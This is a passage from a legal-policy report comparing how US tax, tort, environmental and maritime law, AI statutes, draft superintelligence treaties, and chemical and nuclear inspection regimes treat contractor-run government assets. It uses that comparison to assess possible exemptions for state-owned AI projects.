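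The companies were privately owned, and officials did not run their daily operations. They ordered goods in their own names, and Sandia generally needed advance approval only for purchases above $100,000. Sandia took no fee, but it and Western Electric received free licences to use communications inventions from the laboratory. The justices contrasted these arrangements with a 1954 case in which Arkansas could not tax sales to a federal contractor. That contractor had bought goods openly as the government's agent, with official approval for each purchase, and only the government owed the seller money.

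Two years into the lawsuit, the government amended the companies' contracts to call them its agents for certain purposes. The justices saw this as an obvious attempt to strengthen its case and gave it no weight. They also noted that the government could have used its own employees. It chose companies because it wanted their expertise without applying burdensome federal purchasing rules to them. A government that added the word "agent" to an AI developer's contract shortly before an inspection could expect similar scepticism.

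Congress can grant wider immunity by statute, and for a time it did. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred states from taxing the Atomic Energy Commission's "activities". In 1952 the Supreme Court decided that this word covered the work of management contractors, which exempted them from state tax. Congress repealed the provision, a single sentence, the next year, so the contractors lost their exemption even though their work had not changed.

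The U.S. Supreme Court repeated the New Mexico test in 1999, when it let Arizona tax a company that built roads for the Bureau of Indian Affairs. A contractor is therefore separate from the government when a state imposes an ordinary tax. But it shares the government's protection against discrimination, so a state may not single out federal contractors for worse treatment. In 2022 the justices struck down a Washington State law on workers' compensation because it applied only to people doing federal work at Hanford.

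### Who pays for an accident

While the government was claiming tax immunity for its New Mexico contractors, it denied responsibility for injuries their employees caused. It could take both positions because injury claims fall under a different law, the Federal Tort Claims Act. That act lets people sue the United States over the carelessness of federal employees, but it excludes contractors.

The test for telling a contractor from a federal agency comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Orleans* (1976). A nonprofit council that ran anti-poverty programmes in Ohio arranged an outing for local children. Its van was too small, so its employees asked two young men to drive some of the children in private cars. One car hit a parked truck, injuring a boy named Joseph Orleans. He and his father sued the United States, arguing that the council was in effect a federal agency.

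They had some evidence for this, since all the council's money came from a federal office, which had once withheld funding until the council reorganised and appointed a new chairman. The justices still ruled for the government. They asked whether federal officials supervised the council's daily operations, with the power "to control the detailed physical performance of the contractor", and held that federal funding and rules were not enough. The justices had taken the same approach in a 1973 case about a county jail that held federal prisoners. The federal prison bureau set standards for the jail and could inspect it, but had no authority to supervise its staff.

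The Ohio council was a local charity, not a government-owned plant, but judges also apply the test to commercial work. In *Kendall Norman v. United States of America*, a federal appeals court used it in 1997 to dismiss a claim because any negligence was by a contractor, Elwyn Industries.

UT-Battelle supervises the scientists at Oak Ridge, so someone hurt by a scientist's carelessness would usually have to sue the company, even if the government later reimbursed it. A government official's approval of a training run at an AI laboratory would probably not be close enough supervision to make the United States liable either.

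### Contractors who claim the government's immunity

A contractor facing a lawsuit may argue that it should share the government's immunity because it was only doing the government's work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Alejandro Menocal* (2026).

GEO runs a private detention center in Colorado for the federal immigration service. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued GEO on behalf of people held there, alleging that it made detainees clean the common areas without pay and could punish those who refused with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. GEO paid them $1 a day for other work, such as cooking and laundry. GEO replied that its contract authorised these policies. The trial judge found that the contract did not require GEO to adopt them, and GEO tried to appeal immediately.

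GEO relied on a 1940 case, *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* The government had hired a company to build dikes in the Missouri River, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had stayed within its instructions.

Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that *Yearsley* gives contractors a defence rather than an immunity. An immune defendant avoids trial even if it acted unlawfully, whereas a contractor using *Yearsley* must show that it acted within a lawful authorisation. The government's immunity does not pass to its contractors. The federal government had supported Menocal on this point. The vote was 9–0, with Justices Thomas and Alito each writing separately, according to SCOTUSblog's *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026).

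The ruling settled when GEO could appeal and left for trial whether it had broken the law. But the reasoning would matter to a company running an AI laboratory. The company might have a good defence against a claim for damages if officials lawfully ordered a particular training run and the company followed their instructions. It probably would not if officials approved only the budget and the company chose a dangerous method.

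### Pollution at government-owned plants

The Congressional Research Service (1990) noted that almost all the major environmental laws apply to federal sites as they do to private ones. It was harder to say what regulators could do when a federal site broke those laws.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cannot sue another federal agency, according to EPA's *Overview of the Enforcement Process for Federal Facilities*. The Justice Department considers the executive branch one body that cannot sue itself, though states, tribes and citizens' groups can still sue. Some statutes, including the Clean Air Act, let EPA fine a federal facility or order it to comply. Under others, such as the Clean Water Act, EPA generally must negotiate an agreement with the responsible agency.

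The contractor does not have the agency's protection. Environmental laws often impose duties on a site's operator as well as its owner, so government ownership of the site does not exempt the company that runs it. In a 1994 policy on government-owned, contractor-operated plants, EPA told its staff to treat the operator like any other private party, which meant they could order it to comply, fine it or take it to court.

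EPA had already done this at two army ammunition plants. At the Lone Star plant, EPA filed a complaint against the contractor and proposed a penalty because the contractor was responsible for handling hazardous waste and could correct the violations. At Ravenna, EPA turned to the contractor after long correspondence with the federal agency failed to settle the matter. EPA pursued the contractor partly because it could not easily compel the agency.

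EPA's staff look at what a company does and do not treat the contract as conclusive. EPA can penalise a contractor even if the contract says the government will cover the contractor's losses. A government agency and its contractor can both be operators of the same site, in which case both may have to sign its permit. EPA's table of facility types classifies a government-owned, contractor-operated plant as "Federal", even though EPA treats the operator as private for enforcement.

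The same approach could apply to an AI data center. If a contractor violated air pollution rules by running backup generators there, EPA could take enforcement action against the company even if the government owned every machine on the site.

### The spill from the USNS Fisher

The US case closest to an exemption for AI systems that a state "owns and operates" concerns the USNS Fisher, a ship that the Navy owned and used mainly to carry military vehicles and containers. Under a 2010 contract, a private company, American Overseas Marine (AMSEA), supplied the crew and maintained the ship.

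In July 2014 the Fisher was in a Boston dry dock for routine maintenance when more than 11,000 gallons of diesel spilled from the ship. AMSEA's crew, the only people allowed to transfer fuel, had allegedly been careless. The dock's owner, Boston Ship Repair, stopped the fuel from reaching the harbour and spent almost $3 million on the clean-up. Its insurer, Ironshore, covered the cost and sued both AMSEA and the United States.

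Ironshore relied mainly on the Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed in 1990 after the Exxon Valdez disaster in Alaska. The act makes a ship's owner or operator pay for a spill even if nobody was careless, but it exempts any "public vessel". It defines a public vessel as one "owned or bareboat chartered and operated by the United States", a state or a foreign nation, "except when the vessel is engaged in commerce" (Hartmann 2018, *First Circuit Clarifies Public Vessel Status Under the Oil Pollution Act*). To bareboat charter a ship is to hire it without a crew.

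In *Ironshore Specialty Insurance Co. v. United States* (2017), everyone agreed that the Navy owned the Fisher. Ironshore argued that the exemption did not apply because AMSEA alone operated it. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, rejected this argument in an opinion by Judge Lipez.

The judges reasoned as follows:

- The Oil Pollution Act does not define "operated", so they looked at how other laws used the term "public vessel".
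- The Public Vessels Act of 1925 lets people sue the United States for damage done by public vessels. Courts had long applied it to government ships with private crews. In a 1966 case about a navy tanker, another appeals court had thought the point almost too obvious to argue.
- Courts try to give a term the same meaning in laws on the same subject. The First Circuit presumed that Congress knew the established meaning in 1990 and intended to keep it.
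- A House committee's report on the bill had described public vessels broadly, as vessels that perform governmental functions.

From this they derived a four-part test. The United States must own the ship or hire it on a bareboat charter. The ship must serve a public purpose, the contractor must work under the government's "operational control", and the ship must not engage in commerce.

The evidence of control came from the Navy's contract, which put the Fisher under the "ultimate operational control" of one of five military commands. AMSEA needed approval for any subcontract above $100,000, and the ship's master had to follow a Navy manual and any further Navy instructions. AMSEA could not use the ship for its own profit. The judges concluded that the United States both owned and operated the Fisher, which made the ship exempt.

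The exemption removed strict liability, but the First Circuit revived Ironshore's separate claim that the United States had been negligent under ordinary maritime law. It dismissed the negligence claim against AMSEA because a company crewing a public vessel is legally the government's agent, and the relevant statute lets the injured party sue only the United States. In the Orleans case, by contrast, the United States was not liable because a contractor had done the work.

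### The objection that the ruling contradicts the text

The maritime law firm Chalos Law argues in its commentary *First Circuit Finds a Vessel Owned by the United States but Operated* that the decision directly contradicts the statute. Congress required that the government own "and" operate the ship, but government employees did not run the Fisher. In the firm's view, the judges merely tried to explain this away.

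The criticism has some force. The 1925 act does not define "public vessel", so judges interpreting it never had to give effect to the words "and operated", which Congress included in its 1990 definition. Those words would add very little if government ownership and a public purpose were always enough.

But the First Circuit required more than ownership. A ship that the Navy owned and leased to a shipping company would probably fail its test, because the company would decide where the ship went. The definition also doesn't require the government to be the only operator. The Navy chose the Fisher's missions while AMSEA ran its pumps and engines, and an ordinary English speaker could say that each operated the ship. EPA takes a similar view of plants with two operators.

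The ruling is more vulnerable on the evidence, because the judges relied on the contract's wording early in the lawsuit, before Ironshore could investigate how much control the Navy used in practice. An AI contract could also give officials "ultimate operational control", even if they could not understand the developer's decisions. A court that followed the First Circuit might find that wording sufficient, while EPA's staff would want to know who made the decisions.

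The First Circuit required operation for both ships the government owned and ships it hired on a bareboat charter. A reader could also apply the words "and operated" only to the chartered ships, in which case any ship the government owned would qualify without further proof.

No other appeals court had ruled on the question, and courts in other regions need not follow the decision. Hartmann thinks the reasoning could extend to other laws that use the term "public vessel". It might also cover federally owned research ships run by research institutions, if the government controls their schedules or operations. An AI laboratory run by a university for the government would have a similar structure.

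### When a public vessel engages in commerce

The commerce exception limits how a government can use an exempt ship. Nobody in the Ironshore case claimed that the Fisher was engaged in commerce, so the First Circuit did not have to examine the exception. The House committee had defined commercial service as any trade or business that involves transporting goods or people, except service as a combat vessel.

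If the Navy had used the Fisher to carry new cars to Europe for paying customers, the exemption would presumably have lapsed for that voyage, even though the government would still have owned the ship and the same crew might have worked under the same orders. The exemption could have applied again when the ship went back to carrying army trucks. Because the definition uses the word "when", the ship's status can change even if its owner stays the same.

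AMSEA presumably made money from its contract, but that did not make the Fisher a commercial ship. In the New Mexico ruling, however, the justices regarded a company's use of government property for profit as the company's own commercial activity, even when the work benefited the government.

A similar exception for AI would cover a government that sold access to its exempt model. But it would be harder to enforce, because copies of one model can do military and commercial work at the same time, while a ship makes only one voyage at a time. Drafters would have to decide whether commercial use of one copy ended the exemption for all of them.

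### Why the tests differ

Courts and regulators look for different facts because these laws protect different interests.

| Law | Deciding question | Usual status of the operator | Purpose behind the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| State taxation | Can the company and the government realistically be separate in the taxed activity? | Private | To stop states from taxing the government itself without depriving them of revenue from its contractors |
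| Federal Tort Claims Act | Do federal officials supervise the daily work? | Private | To limit the government's liability to the carelessness of its own employees |
| Environmental enforcement | Does the company run the regulated activity? | Private | To make whoever can correct a violation do so |
| Oil Pollution Act | Does the government own the ship and control its operations for a public purpose? | Governmental | To keep strict liability away from ships doing government work |

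Applying a test from one area of law in another can reverse the result. The government owned Sandia's laboratory and directed its work for a public purpose, so Sandia would have had a strong claim to tax immunity under the First Circuit's approach. Under the Orleans test, Ironshore could have argued that AMSEA was a separate contractor because its own crew handled the fuel. The Navy's manual and the Navy's power to instruct the master might have defeated that argument, but the outcome would have been much less certain.

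None of these decisions would bind the other parties to an AI treaty. Governments normally interpret a treaty by the ordinary meaning of its words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. American officials could cite the Fisher case as evidence that a state can "operate" something through a contractor. A foreign government could reply by citing the Sandia case, or the Justice Department's 1987 statement to Congress that it treated government contractors like any other private party for law enforcement purposes.

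## What existing AI laws and draft treaties exempt

Whether a contractor counts as part of the state would matter most under an agreement that exempted state-owned AI systems. The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and California's law on frontier models contain no such exemption. Their exemptions differ, and depend on a system's purpose, its stage of development or the terms of a government contract. A company building a model for a government could therefore be exempt under one and covered by another, even if the same agency owned the model throughout.

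### The EU AI Act and the word "exclusively"

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems that are sold or used "exclusively" for defence, military or national security purposes, whatever kind of entity does the work. The entity may be public or private, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, one of the introductory notes that help courts interpret the Act.

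A defence contractor therefore has the same exemption from the EU AI Act as the ministry that hires it. If a company in Toulouse trains a targeting model for the French army and supplies it to nobody else, the model falls outside the Act whether the army or the company owns the weights. State ownership would not exempt a model that the French tax office used to choose people for audits, because the Act also applies to public authorities.

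If the company sells one model to the army for planning supply routes and to the public as a chatbot, it no longer supplies the model exclusively for defence, so it has to meet the Act's requirements. The army's own use still falls outside the Act, because the exclusion applies "where and in so far" as the purpose is military. If the company trained a separate version for the army alone, that version would probably be exempt, but the public one would not.

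When an exempt system gains civilian customers, the company must comply with the EU AI Act, but it will have built the system without the checks on data and risk management that apply to many civilian products. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that an assessment at this point comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected their data and trained the model. Another interviewee replied that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice. Those standards may be reassuring for a radar system, but a secret AGI project would be harder to assess afterwards because many of its training records might be classified.

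The exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions AI "systems", while the Act has separate duties for companies that sell general-purpose AI models. Article 2 also has an exemption for scientific research, which covers both systems and models. A regulator could therefore argue that a company selling a general-purpose model to an army must still meet the duties for models. The government could reply that Article 2(3) also protects its powers over national security, whatever type of entity it entrusts with the work.

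EU judges might also narrow the protection for contractors. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when governments made telecoms companies pass customer data to intelligence agencies. The judges distinguished duties placed on private companies from work the state did itself. The AI Act's wording on the type of entity appears to remove that distinction, but an article on the legal website Verfassungsblog raises the possibility that the court will interpret the Act in line with its earlier rulings.

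National security is also hard to separate from public security, according to the article, and the Act does not exclude public security. A contractor's model that searched airport footage for terrorists could plausibly serve both purposes.

An American AGI project would come under the Act only if it had some connection to the EU, such as customers there. A model that the US government kept for its own use at home would normally fall outside the Act for that reason alone.

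### How the European convention treats contractors

The Council of Europe's convention mentions contractors' work more directly. Article 3 requires governments to apply the convention's rules to the AI activities of public authorities and of "private actors acting on their behalf". The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) gives work under a contract with a public authority as an example. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is good evidence of what the negotiators meant.

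For other private companies, governments must still address the risks, but they can choose between applying the convention's principles and taking other suitable measures. A developer might therefore face stricter rules when it runs a welfare ministry's benefits system than when it sells a chatbot to the public. Working for the state makes the convention more likely to apply, which is the opposite of an exemption for state ownership.

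Three other provisions could still release the contractor:

- **National security:** A government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. The explanatory report adds that the type of entity carrying them out makes no difference. The activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.
- **National defence:** Defence matters fall outside the convention altogether, without those conditions. The negotiators took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.
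- **Research and development:** The convention does not cover work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exemption would probably be the first to matter for an AGI project, because it could cover years of training even if the project had no military purpose. It offers less protection once the model is in use, because the negotiators intended that a model in use should in principle comply with the convention, including in its design and development. A contractor that had kept poor records during training might then struggle to show that the model had complied.

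Suppose a government hires a company to build a general-purpose model in a sealed laboratory. The research exemption probably applies at first. If the army later uses one copy to plan air defences, that use falls outside the convention because it is a defence matter. If the interior ministry has the company run another copy to help decide asylum claims, the convention covers that work, because the company is acting for a public authority and national security is not usually at stake. Under the Council of Europe report, dual-use systems are likewise exempt only as far as the activity relates to national security.

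A government cannot add its own exemption for state projects when it joins the convention. The convention permits only one type of reservation, for federal countries whose constituent states have their own powers, and it must still apply to the central government. The United States therefore could not ratify it with a reservation for a federal AGI laboratory, although it could still use the exemptions for security and defence.

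As of September 2026, the convention needed four more ratifications to enter into force. It would take effect at least three months after the fourth. For example, if the fourth came on January 10, the convention would enter into force on May 1.

The United States signed the convention on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature, according to the European Commission's *COM(2025)265* (2025). Portfolio notes that signatories must already avoid steps that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty is much weaker than applying the convention to every contractor.

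### California's exemption for federal contracts

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its definition of a frontier developer depends on who trains the model, not on who owns the chips or weights. A contractor training a large enough model in a government-owned data center would normally count as the developer. If the contractor started with an existing model, the computing power used to train that model would count towards the law's threshold along with the contractor's own.

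But the text on AGORA includes an unusual exception for frontier developers that have contracts with federal government entities. The act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts with" the terms of such a contract. Because the exemption depends on the contract, a company could own the data center and the weights and still benefit, while the operator of a government-owned laboratory would not if its contract did not conflict with the act.

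The words "strictly" and "to the extent" keep the exception fairly narrow. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model they deploy. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

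If a Pentagon contract forbids a company to reveal what a classified model can do, the company can still publish its safety framework, because the act lets it remove details to protect national security. If the contract also forbids the company to tell state officials about an incident, the company cannot obey both the contract and the act, so its duty to report that incident to the state would lapse. Its other duties would continue, including those for its commercial models.

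The exception could also weaken protection for whistleblowers. The act bars developers from using contracts to stop safety employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority. If a federal contract allowed reports only to federal officials, employees could lose the act's protection for reports to the state, though they would keep it for reports to federal authorities.

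Federal officials would have considerable power over the exception's scope. It does not require a contract's secrecy terms to be necessary for national security, so an agency could write them broadly and displace more of the state law than it needed to. A developer that wanted less state oversight would have little reason to object.

Subcontractors might not qualify. If the private operator of a national laboratory hired a frontier developer, the developer's contract would be with the operator. To use the exception, the developer would have to show that the operator was itself a "federal government entity". This would be difficult because US courts and regulators have often treated such operators as private companies.

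The act also leaves "lawful activity of the federal government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk. This exclusion would cover the risk from a lawful cyberattack by a federal agency using a frontier model. A contractor's training run would less clearly count as the government's activity. The contractor would have a better case if federal officials had ordered that run than if they had only paid for it.

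California's exception for federal contracts would not help a contractor elsewhere, and it is unclear whether New York's RAISE Act or Illinois' SB 315 has a similar exception. Without one, a developer in those states could still argue that federal law overrides the state's requirements, but it might have to prove this in court.

### Draft treaties on superintelligence

A treaty to prevent superintelligence would have little effect if governments could exempt their own projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that would be led by the United States and China and would bind governments as well as companies. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability.

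Each government would promise not to conduct a training run above 10^24 operations, one hundredth of California's threshold, and not to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" conduct one. A government laboratory, its contractor and a private developer would all face the same limit, so nobody would have to decide which category a project belonged to.

A military purpose would not exempt a project from the draft treaty. The draft treats unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if a defence ministry only wanted a better system for moving supplies. An international technical body could grant exceptions for activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but the United States or China could veto them. Any company, including a government contractor, might get an exception for a medical model.

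The draft's articles on training, chips and research contain no exemption for state-owned systems. Scher and colleagues regard secret state-backed projects as one of the main threats to the agreement, and an ownership exemption would let a government run the same kind of project openly.

The draft treaty would allow different inspections for military and intelligence data centers. It would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. A sensitive site could use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. If the monitoring could not rule out banned work on the chips, the operator would have to switch them off.

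This lighter treatment depends on how sensitive the site is and how likely it is to do AI work, so a contractor's data center could qualify if it held military secrets, while a government's weather computer might not. Scher and colleagues concede that countries might find the different treatment unfair.

The draft's voting rules could give the United States and China an advantage that the draft does not call an exemption. Inspectors would need the agreement of every member of the executive council to visit a suspected secret site at short notice. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so the United States could block an inspection of an American project. The project would still be illegal, and China could look for it using satellites and other intelligence. A smaller country outside the council would have no veto over inspections of its own sites.

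The draft international agreement would protect contractors and public officials who report violations, and it would cancel any contract term that limits those reports, even in a federal contract. Under California's law, by contrast, a federal contract can override the state's whistleblower protections.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development that relied on a limit on computing power and borrowed some principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Such a limit can apply to a training run without anyone establishing who owns the machines. Governments that wanted to protect their own projects would have to negotiate an exemption and decide whether it covered contractors.

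| Instrument | Legal status | What the exemption depends on | Result for a government contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties applying in stages | An exclusively military, defence or national security purpose | Exempt for exclusively military or security work; otherwise covered, even if the state owns the system |
| Council of Europe convention | Not in force as of September 2026 | A security or defence purpose, or a system still in development | Covered when acting for a public authority, unless one of the exemptions applies |
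| California SB 53 | In effect since January 1, 2026 | A strict conflict with a federal contract, or federal law that overrides the act | Covered, except for duties that conflict with the contract or federal law |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Proposal published in 2025 | The type of activity, with international permission | Covered like a government laboratory, with lighter inspections possible at sensitive sites |

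## How arms control and maritime rules treat contractor-run state assets

Older treaties have required governments to decide when a company's work counts as the state's. The United States has rules on this for chemical plants, nuclear laboratories, cargo ships and aircraft, and some of them are closer to an ownership exemption than anything in AI law.

### Chemical plants and the purpose test

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force on April 29, 1997. It bans chemical weapons, but many chemicals that could go into them also have ordinary uses in flame retardants, printing ink or insecticides. Member states therefore have to declare certain plants and let the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, based in The Hague, inspect them.

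In the United States, the Commerce Department enforces these duties on industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* includes the rule on which facilities its regulations cover, 15 CFR 710.2. The rule has three steps:

1. **Leave out the Defense and Energy Departments.** The regulations apply to every facility in the country except those of these two departments and of any other agency that asks to be excluded. If the army makes a listed chemical at a plant run by its own employees, the regulations do not apply. If the Agriculture Department makes the same chemical in its own laboratory, they do, unless the department has opted out.
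2. **Count contractor-run plants as the government's.** A facility belongs to the government if an agency owns and operates it, or leases and operates it, even if a contractor does the operating. The army's plant therefore stays outside the regulations if the army hires a company to run it. The same is true if the army rents the building from a private landlord.
3. **Do not count plants whose tenant chooses the purpose.** A government-owned facility is not a government facility if an agency has leased it to a company that may "independently decide for what purposes to use" it. If the army lets an empty workshop to a paint maker, and the paint maker is free to switch to glue, the regulations apply to the workshop.

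The third step is the purpose test. Suppose a company uses its own staff to make solvent in an army building. The plant is the government's if the company is under contract to make what the army orders, but private if the company rents the building and makes solvent because the army happens to be its best customer. An inspector would have to read the contract to tell the difference.

The rule does not specify how much freedom a tenant needs. Most leases forbid something, and a tenant who may make any chemical except explosives still seems to decide the purpose independently, while one who needs the army's approval for each new product probably does not. Officials would have to judge the cases in between.

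A plant that a company both owns and runs counts as private even if it works only for the army, because the government neither owns nor leases it. The regulations define a facility as a plant site, a plant or a unit of equipment, so one army base could contain both a government plant and a private one.

The same regulations later give a shorter description that covers all facilities "owned by or leased to" the government, including contractor-run ones, but leaves out the purpose test. Under that description, the paint maker's workshop would be a government facility. The longer definition presumably prevails because it is meant to govern the regulations as a whole, but drafters of an AI agreement should define the term only once.

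### Government plants still get inspected

A plant outside the Commerce Department's regulations is still covered by the Convention. A State Department rule, 22 CFR 103.2, reproduced in eCFR's *Definitions*, names a "lead agency" to carry out the declaration and inspection requirements at each facility. The Defense Department is responsible for its own facilities, and the Energy Department is responsible for its own, including the national laboratories and the nuclear weapons complex. The Commerce Department is responsible for the rest. An agency that opts out of Commerce's regulations has to carry out the declaration and inspection requirements itself.

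If a UT-Battelle chemist at Oak Ridge made enough of a listed chemical to require a declaration, the Energy Department would have to arrange the declaration and any inspection. Government ownership thus determines which officials do the paperwork and escort the inspectors, but it does not exempt the site from inspection.

Loose wording does little harm here because so little depends on the classification. For agencies that opt out, the State Department's rule covers facilities that they own "or" operate, while Commerce's definition requires both. An agency that owned a laboratory and let a company choose its purpose might therefore share responsibility with Commerce, but the two could easily resolve the overlap. If the same words decided whether foreign inspectors could enter an AI data center, the discrepancy could cause a diplomatic dispute.

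The Convention's ban also doesn't depend on ownership. Members promise never to develop or keep chemical weapons "under any circumstances". A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical attack, and military uses that don't depend on the chemical's poisonous effects. An army may therefore keep toxic rocket fuel to propel missiles.

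### How managed access protects secrets

Inspectors can check a secret laboratory through managed access, in which the host government negotiates what they may see but must still let them establish whether the site complies. The government can remove papers from desks, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to testing whether listed chemicals are present, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of inspecting them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

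Suppose inspectors suspect that a locked room at a weapons laboratory contains a nerve agent. Staff could cover a classified machine in the room, admit one inspector, and allow a test that shows only whether the agent is present. The inspector would learn almost nothing about the machine.

This works well for chemicals because inspectors are looking for particular substances, which they can usually detect without learning what else the laboratory does. It also depends on the host's cooperation. In 1998 Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Convention has no matching exception, so a refusal could be legal under US law and still break the treaty.

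### Nuclear inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of all their peaceful nuclear material. The United States, which the treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state, has no such duty. President Johnson nevertheless offered in 1967 to accept inspections at American facilities, except those excluded for national security.

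Colin Powell, then secretary of state, explained the reason in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), a set of documents prepared for the Senate. Inspections cost money and might expose a company's secrets, and the United States wanted to show other countries that its own industry would also bear these burdens. Powell considered the offer critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980. It covers all civil nuclear facilities except those of "direct national security significance", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol Bulletin* (2008).

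After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned how far Iraq had got with a secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving a model Additional Protocol, under which governments report more of their nuclear activities and inspectors can visit more places. The United States signed its own version in 1998. In its findings in the U.S. Code, Congress describes American participation as "completely voluntary".

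The American regulations for the protocol use almost the same purpose test as the chemical rules. The U.S. Department of Commerce counts contractor-operated locations as the government's, but not government property leased to a private organisation that may decide for itself how to use it. The department's *Scope of the APR* (2008) excludes locations of the Energy, Defense and State Departments and the Central Intelligence Agency, as well as locations that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates, whoever owns them. Unlike the chemical rules, it does not let other agencies opt out.

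These regulations also mainly divide work among agencies. The Energy Department, the Commerce Department and the NRC each collect information for the American declaration to the IAEA. Article 1.b of the protocol, known as the national security exclusion, is the provision that keeps inspectors away. It allows the United States to withhold access to activities "with direct national security significance" and to locations and information associated with them. The NRC's question-and-answer page, *Additional Protocol*, describes the American text as nearly identical to the model protocol except for this article.

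Article 1.b does not mention who owns a site. An Energy Department laboratory that studied only civilian reactors would not qualify for the exclusion, while a private company's workshop could qualify if it made parts for nuclear submarines. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a State Department analysis, says the United States has "sole discretion" to decide what is significant enough, so the IAEA cannot overrule it.

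Congress used both ownership and significance as tests when it put the protocol into American law. The U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* forbids declaring or inspecting any current or former Defense or Energy Department site "of direct national security significance". The ban covers only sites that meet both tests, but a private site may still qualify under Article 1.b.

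In one respect, working for the government makes a contractor more likely to face inspection. The protocol requires the United States to declare certain nuclear research that it funds, authorises or controls, or that someone carries out on its behalf. The European convention on AI treats contractors similarly. Government funding can therefore bring a company's research under the protocol, although the national security exclusion can still exempt it.

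### How the exclusion reaches a private site

Suppose the Pentagon pays a company to develop a small reactor for military bases. The company does the research in its own building with its own staff, so no government agency owns or leases the site. The Pentagon's purchasing rules, known as DFARS, could still put the research off limits to the IAEA.

The process begins with the contract. DFARS's *Contract clause* requires a notification clause in contracts for research or major weapons programmes that involve fissionable materials, other radiological source materials, or technologies directly related to nuclear power. The reactor contract would therefore need this clause.

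Under DFARS's *Requirement for Contractor to Notify DoD if the Contractors Activities are Subject* (2009), the company must notify the Pentagon immediately when it finds that it has to report its research to the Commerce Department or the NRC under the protocol.

Under DFARS's *National security exclusion*, the official in charge of the reactor programme can then either order a security assessment to find out whether inspectors could visit and under what conditions, or send the relevant treaty office a written case for excluding the location. The Pentagon's nuclear treaty manager collects all the exclusions and sends the list to the Commerce Department. If the reactor site is on the list, the United States leaves it out of its declaration, and the IAEA may never learn of the research.

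The Department of Defense's *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2019) tells officials to use managed access as much as they can during a visit and to apply the exclusion when managed access would not be enough. That sounds restrained, but other parts of the instruction favour secrecy:

- The exclusion can cover any programme that the Pentagon funds for military, national security or homeland defence purposes, including research.
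- It can cover a private site merely because inspectors there might gain access to a defence site nearby.
- If officials lack the information to decide, they exclude the site until they have it.
- Officials can withdraw a site that is already open to inspection if circumstances change, either for a fixed period or indefinitely.

The exclusion does not apply to American government property abroad. There, the United States has to raise the matter with the host country.

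Such a broad exclusion does limited damage to the nuclear system, because the IAEA is not trying to prove that the United States has no nuclear weapons. American participation mainly helps persuade other countries that the rules are fair, and gives the IAEA practice with new inspection methods. But if an agreement meant to stop dangerous AI development in the United States included a similar clause, the government could exempt the sites that mattered most.

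Non-nuclear-weapon states do not get the exclusion. They can use managed access to protect commercial secrets, safety and information that might help others build a bomb, but unlike the United States, they have no right to use it for activities of direct national security significance. If an AI agreement gave some governments a similar privilege, they would have to justify it to the rest, and the agreement would lack the nuclear treaty's existing division between two classes of state.

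### Ships that the state owns or operates

Under Article 236 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty's rules on protecting the marine environment do not apply to warships, naval auxiliaries and other ships that a state owns or operates, as long as they are "for the time being" used only on government non-commercial service. Governments must still make sure these ships follow the rules as far as is reasonable and practicable.

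Immunity from arrest and search is a wider and older protection. The US Supreme Court recognised it for foreign naval vessels in 1812, according to Tufts University's *Sovereign Immunity*. The United States has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, but the US Navy's *Sovereign Immunity Policy* (2021) claims immunity under customary international law for ships that meet almost the same test as in the convention's Article 236.

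The word "or" makes this test much easier to satisfy than the Oil Pollution Act's requirement that the government own "and" operate a ship. The Navy's title to the USNS Fisher alone would have met the first half of the test, regardless of who ran the pumps. A company-owned ship can also qualify if the state operates it.

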